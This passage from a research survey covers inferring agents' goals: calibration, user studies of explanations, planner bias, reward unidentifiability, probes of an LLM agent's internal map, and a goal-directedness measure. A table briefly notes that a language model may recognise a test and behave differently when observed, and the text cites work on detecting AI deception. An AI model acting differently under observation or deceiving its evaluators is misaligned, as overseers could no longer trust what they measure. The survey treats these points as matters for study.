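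**Calibration.** A method is calibrated if the things it considers 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. The Brier score measures calibration together with how informative the probabilities are. For a single case it is

$$B = \sum_g \big(P(g \mid O) - y_g\big)^2$$

where $y_g$ is 1 for the true candidate and 0 for the others, and lower is better. If the engineer is searching, a probability of 0.9 for Search scores 0.02, an even split scores 0.50 and a probability of 0.05 scores 1.81. The score therefore rewards a method for answering "either" when the evidence is ambiguous.

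**Next action.** A recogniser can predict the next action $a$ by averaging over the candidates:

$$P(a \mid s, O) = \sum_g P(g \mid O)\, P(a \mid s, g)$$

Suppose the engineer has passed rubble once and now finds more. The observer with equal priors gives an 82% probability that it will pass this rubble too. The observer who began with 95% on Rescue gives only 36%, and so expects the engineer to clear it. These predictions come from the recogniser itself, so they don't test its explanations. To test those, the same reader, a person or a language model, should predict the next action from each explanation in turn.

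*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

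| Explanation | Correct goal chosen |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% |

The 34.9% depends heavily on one goal. Half the time, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the rest. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the sentences about the next action, the more confident they were, the less often they were right. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

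Readers should predict what the agent would do in a state they haven't seen, such as finding rubble while some rooms are still unexplored. If they were asked to name the goal, they could copy it from the explanation and would be right exactly as often as the method was. Some of the explanations should be wrong, to show whether readers notice. The group with no explanation also matters, because people may already predict well without one. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* includes this control, although its reader was a language model.

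Training agents on different rewards, as Towers and colleagues did, would also extend the comparison beyond scripted agents. The researchers would still know what they had rewarded each agent for, but they could not give a recogniser a copy of the agent's code.

### Renaming the rubble

GPT-4's default may have come from words such as "rescue" and "victim" in its prompt. A control can replace these with neutral or invented words, so that a victim becomes a "dax" and removing rubble becomes "blicking a wug". It would also have to change the opening description, the worked examples and the names of the behaviours.

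Nothing changes for the recogniser, because its program treats names as arbitrary labels. If its answers do change, there is a bug. For the language model, there are several possible results:

- It stops favouring Rescue, and its accuracy on Search improves. The familiar words were then the source of the default.
- It continues to favour Rescue. The default then comes from somewhere else, perhaps the worked examples.
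- It gets worse on both behaviours. It was then relying on the words' ordinary meanings to understand the actions.

Gusmão and colleagues suggest testing goal recognition with disguised names in future work. They also propose varying the order of the candidates, which affected their language models' answers. Shuffling the candidates for every question would stop the order from favouring one behaviour.

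### Agents that all plan alike

A recogniser can look better than it is if the test agents plan in a way that suits it. According to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, published in February 2026, the standard test sets all come from planners that use a similar kind of search, and they don't test a recogniser on different ways of reaching the same goal. In one example, five plans build the same tower of blocks. With half of each plan's actions removed, the landmark method identified the tower from only one plan.

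The researchers then generated five plans for each problem in an older test set and counted how many of the five the landmark method solved. With 10% of the actions visible, its precision was 57% if one success out of five was enough, but 13% if it had to solve all five. With every action visible, the figures were 95% and 93%.

Part of that drop comes from requiring all five versions to be solved, and has nothing to do with planners. A recogniser that solves each version 80% of the time, independently of the others, would solve all five only 33% of the time. The paper also contrasts an accuracy of 85% on the old test set, at 10% observability, with lower figures on the new one. But the old result falls between the new figures of 76% if all five versions must be solved and 89% if one is enough. Accuracy in this paper is the share of candidates correctly accepted or rejected, so with 20 candidates,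 a recogniser that selects one wrong goal instead of the right one still scores 90%. The experiment shows that the landmark method can depend heavily on which plan it sees, but not that the old test sets favour it over other recognisers, because the researchers tested no others.

Researchers should write several versions of each behaviour, develop the recogniser and the prompts on some of them, and test them on the rest. In the rescue scene, for example, one version of the Search engineer could visit the nearest unexplored room first, and another could work through the grid row by row.

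### Records that don't match the model

*Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* (Rabkina, Kathnaraju and colleagues, 2020) compared the planner-based recogniser of Höller and colleagues with Analogical Theory of Mind in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things. A simulated player pursued one of seven goals, such as obtaining bread or beef. Analogical Theory of Mind had no handwritten plans. It compared each new record with earlier records of the same player and picked the goal of the most similar ones.

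| Record | Planner-based | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions as the player planned them | 100% | 92% |
| Actions as carried out | 63% | 90% |
| The same without targets, with a model that expects them | 30% | 90% |
| The same without targets, with a matching model | 63% | 88% |

Here a target is what the player is walking towards or looking at, which an outside observer couldn't know for certain. Guessing would have been right 14% to 24% of the time.

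The planner-based recogniser did worse as the record became less informative, but the table suggests that the main problem was a mismatch between its model and the record rather than missing information. The large drop in performance came when the record switched from actions as planned to actions as carried out, before the targets were hidden. Hiding the targets did not hurt its performance once its model matched the record.

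In *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents*, Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen. A player who harvests wheat sometimes picks it up just by standing close enough, so the record contains no separate action for gathering it. As they used it, the recogniser accepted only records that exactly matched the beginning of a plan, so one missing action could rule out the true goal.

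Their larger test also included ELEXIR, the grammar-based recogniser, and a new analogy method that used handwritten plans instead of training. On complete action sequences, the F1 scores were 0.73 for the planner-based recogniser, 0.85 for ELEXIR and 0.81 for analogy. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the actions at random, the planner-based recogniser fell to 0.46 and ELEXIR to 0.54, while analogy stayed at 0.81. But on complete records from the Monroe emergency-response benchmark, analogy scored only 0.41, compared with 0.88 for the planner-based recogniser and 0.92 for ELEXIR. The choice of recogniser can therefore determine whether a language model appears to beat the baseline, so a fair comparison should include more than one.

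Researchers should also test the recogniser's model before testing its inferences. In the rescue scene, the model might assume that an engineer sees rubble on entering a room, while the log records the discovery one turn later. The recogniser could then reject the true explanation because of this timing mismatch. Researchers can catch such errors by replaying every recorded run through the model and checking that it produces the recorded states.

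## When does an inferred goal misdescribe the agent?

A recogniser whose only candidates are Search and Rescue can assign a very high probability to one of them even when the engineer is following the Fixed pattern.

Suppose the engineer makes six moves and has four actions to choose from each time. The Search policy gives each of its moves a probability of 0.2, and the Rescue policy gives each one 0.1. Both policies predict the moves worse than random guessing, which would give 0.25. Bayes' rule doesn't register this, because it only compares the candidates with each other. With equal priors, Search ends up at 98%. Adding a "none of these" candidate that picks actions at random changes the result:

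| Candidate | Probability of the six moves | Posterior, two candidates | Posterior, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.000064 | 98% | 21% |
| Rescue | 0.000001 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Random | 0.000244 | – | 79% |

The new candidate also needs a prior. If that prior is 10%, Search is still more probable after six moves, at 54% to the random candidate's 45%. After twelve such moves, the random candidate's probability is 76%.

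This option detects only behaviour that all the listed candidates predict worse than chance. If the fixed route passed several unexplored rooms, Search might give each move a probability of 0.3 and be selected. "Random" is also a poor description of an engineer whose every step is predictable.

Missing evidence can mislead a recogniser in the same way. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) describes an observer who can place one monitor on a map with a green goal and a purple goal. The best spot is one the agent would pass only on its way to green. If the monitor detects nothing, the observer infers that purple is more likely. This is correct if the agent wants one of the two goals, as the method assumes, but the observer will draw the same inference even if the agent wants something else.

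### What recognisers assume

Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions in research on goal recognition, many of them unstated. They also marked the ones that usually apply when a paper doesn't specify otherwise. Several of these defaults are doubtful for a trained neural policy:

| Default assumption | Does it hold for a neural policy? |
|---|---|
| The observer knows how the environment works | Usually, if the agent runs in a simulator |
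| The agent tries to keep its costs down | Only as far as training taught it to, and perhaps not in unfamiliar states |
| The agent and the observer share a model, including the costs | Often not, because the policy may respond to features that the model leaves out |
| The agent has a single goal | Often not, because many reward functions combine several aims |
| The goal stays the same | Not necessarily, because a change in the state can trigger different behaviour |
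| Being observed doesn't affect the agent | Yes for a small policy with no information about observers, but not reliably for a language model that can recognise a test |

The shared model matters because an agent that is efficient under its own cost function can look irrational under the observer's. Suppose an agent takes a detour because training penalised it for walking next to a cliff. A recogniser that counts only steps may treat the detour as evidence of a different destination.

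Researchers tend to relax these assumptions one or two at a time, but a neural policy can violate several at once. Even the algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed for agents with limited planning needs someone to specify how the planning is limited.

### Opposite goals, same actions

Dropping the assumption of rationality altogether doesn't solve the problem, because every goal then fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by two things. One is a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants. The other is a planner $p$, which here means any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour, however foolish. Together they produce the policy:

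$$\pi = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and ask whether $p$ and $R$ follow from it. They don't. For example, suppose an engineer stands in a corridor with rubble to the west, and always goes west. At least four descriptions fit:

| What the agent wants | Value of west | Value of east | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the rubble | 1 | −1 | Takes the best action |
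| To avoid the rubble | −1 | 1 | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Goes west regardless |
| To do whatever its policy does | 1 | 0 | Takes the best action |

The first two rows are exact opposites. Any description has such an opposite, because reversing both the reward and the way the agent responds to it leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the Boltzmann formula, changing every cost $C$ to $-C$ and $\beta$ to $-\beta$ leaves the term $e^{-\beta C}$ the same. Recognisers rule out the opposite description by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, but observations of the agent alone cannot test that assumption.

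An observer cannot pick out the right description just by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so a description and its opposite are about equally simple. The descriptions in the last two rows are also simple, because a program can build them from the policy with a few extra lines.

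They also argue that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than these. For a human, it would have to specify which habits are biases and how strong each one is. This claim is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest of the argument. A reasonable description could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, but even then simplicity would not distinguish it from its opposite.

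All four descriptions predict the same actions, so a recogniser used only for prediction could return any of them. Explaining the actions requires choosing one, because "it wants to reach the rubble" and "it is trying to avoid the rubble and failing" give different reasons for going west.

### Does it help to watch the agent elsewhere?

The usual reply comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour. An engineer walking north may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. To find out which, an observer can move the rubble to the south and watch again. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments needs relatively few of them to remove most of this ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity is mainly about the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect which actions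 are best.

Two later papers assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that one environment is not enough and two have to be sufficiently different. It also acknowledges that people don't follow the idealised model.

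These results narrow down the reward only if the observer assumes how the agent plans. Observing the agent in more environments can't rule out the opposite reward, since an agent that had that reward and always chose the worst action for it would behave identically everywhere. This is far-fetched for a trained policy, because training normally makes an agent better at earning its reward. A more realistic worry is that the agent makes a systematic planning error that the assumed model doesn't include.

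An observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs may also infer the wrong goal, even if the agent reasons perfectly well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. Only one hand would beat hers, and Bob is unlikely to have it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may be calling because she wants his money and thinks, given the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and call because she thinks his confidence shows that he has the better hand.

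Goals are easier to identify in animals than in language models. A dog's interest in food is clear enough that an observer can infer from its behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain.

Even knowing the goal may not be enough to predict the agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how well each one works for its current patients. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the disease fit everything observed so far but disagree about the new patients. Their equations imply these success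 rates:

| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will prefer treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. An observer can't tell from its past behaviour which it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can sometimes rule out particular decisions, and this is generally easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data.

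### Looking inside the agent

Alice's motive would be clear to someone who could read the procedure she used to decide and understood what each part meant. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, attempted something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that did best in Gusmão and colleagues' recognition test. This time the model was the agent, and it used a complete text map of a grid to move one square at a time towards a marked goal.

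The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 67% in mazes. Rotating a grid, mirroring it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout.

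The next experiment added objects that only looked like goals. When a key opened a door on the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The 75% is less striking than it sounds, because fewer than 3% of the model's moves were suboptimal and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. The prompt also explained how keys open doors, which may have suggested that the key mattered.

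In another grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A recogniser with "get the key" among its candidate goals could easily have inferred that goal, although the prompt asked only for the shortest path to the marked square.

To examine the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Before the model began reasoning, the probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but was less reliable about walls.

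The researchers then calculated which moves would have been optimal if this decoded map were the real one:

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that the decoded map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column gives the share of wrong moves that would have been right on the decoded map, which averaged 58% across the grid sizes. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal could therefore be sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the grid. A recogniser given only the moves might have counted them as evidence for another goal.

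The decoded map explained the smallest share of mistakes in mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. An inaccurate map can also match a wrong move by luck, and a comparison with randomly distorted maps would show how often that happens. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal made the decoded map the better predictor, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

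A second probe was used to test whether the model's activations encoded a plan. It predicted the model's next action correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted the first five actions correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about later moves, but seldom enough to recover a whole plan.

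Being able to read a map from the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer did, but doing this for the part of the prompt that contains the grid amounts to showing the model a different grid.

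The prompt stated the goal, and the researchers trained the probes to find the square marked as the goal, so the probes didn't discover it either. The results are evidence of where the model located that square, which helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. Researchers would need another kind of test to learn what an agent wants when nobody has told it what to pursue.

### Is there a goal at all?

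A recogniser could check whether any goal predicts the behaviour well before it names one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a suitable measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two predictions of the agent's actions. One assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational in pursuing a goal, and the other that it acts at random. If $U$ is the utility function that represents the goal and $A$ is the set of available actions, the score is

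$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for $U$, and the formula uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the agent best. An agent can therefore score above zero even if it makes many mistakes.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

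A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. The score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour. The sign of $\beta$ shows whether the mouse approaches or avoids the cheese, assuming the mouse isn't trying to do the opposite.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its actions more random. The score for reaching the goal area also fell when they enlarged the area from one square to four, because an agent could more easily get there by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest squares in the area, so a narrower goal described it better than the one it had been given.

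A recogniser could use the score as a check by requiring its top candidate to exceed some minimum. Longer runs allow higher scores, so the minimum should be a share of the maximum possible score. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 28% of the maximum. If the top candidate's share is close to zero, the recogniser should report that none of its candidates explains the behaviour.

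A researcher could also measure how much better than chance the rule "repeat the same route" predicts a new run by the engineer with the fixed route. With four actions available, a rule that predicts every move with certainty gains 1.39 per move, the most that any goal could. If Search gains much less, the route is the better description. The test needs a new run because a rule written after the fact can be made to fit any run. MEG has a similar weakness, since any agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over outcomes, such as where the agent ends up.

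A low score doesn't prove that the agent has no goal, because the researcher may have left out the outcome it cares about. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough. And the score applies only to the situations the agent was in. An engineer who follows a fixed route past the rubble could score well for approaching it until someone moved the rubble.
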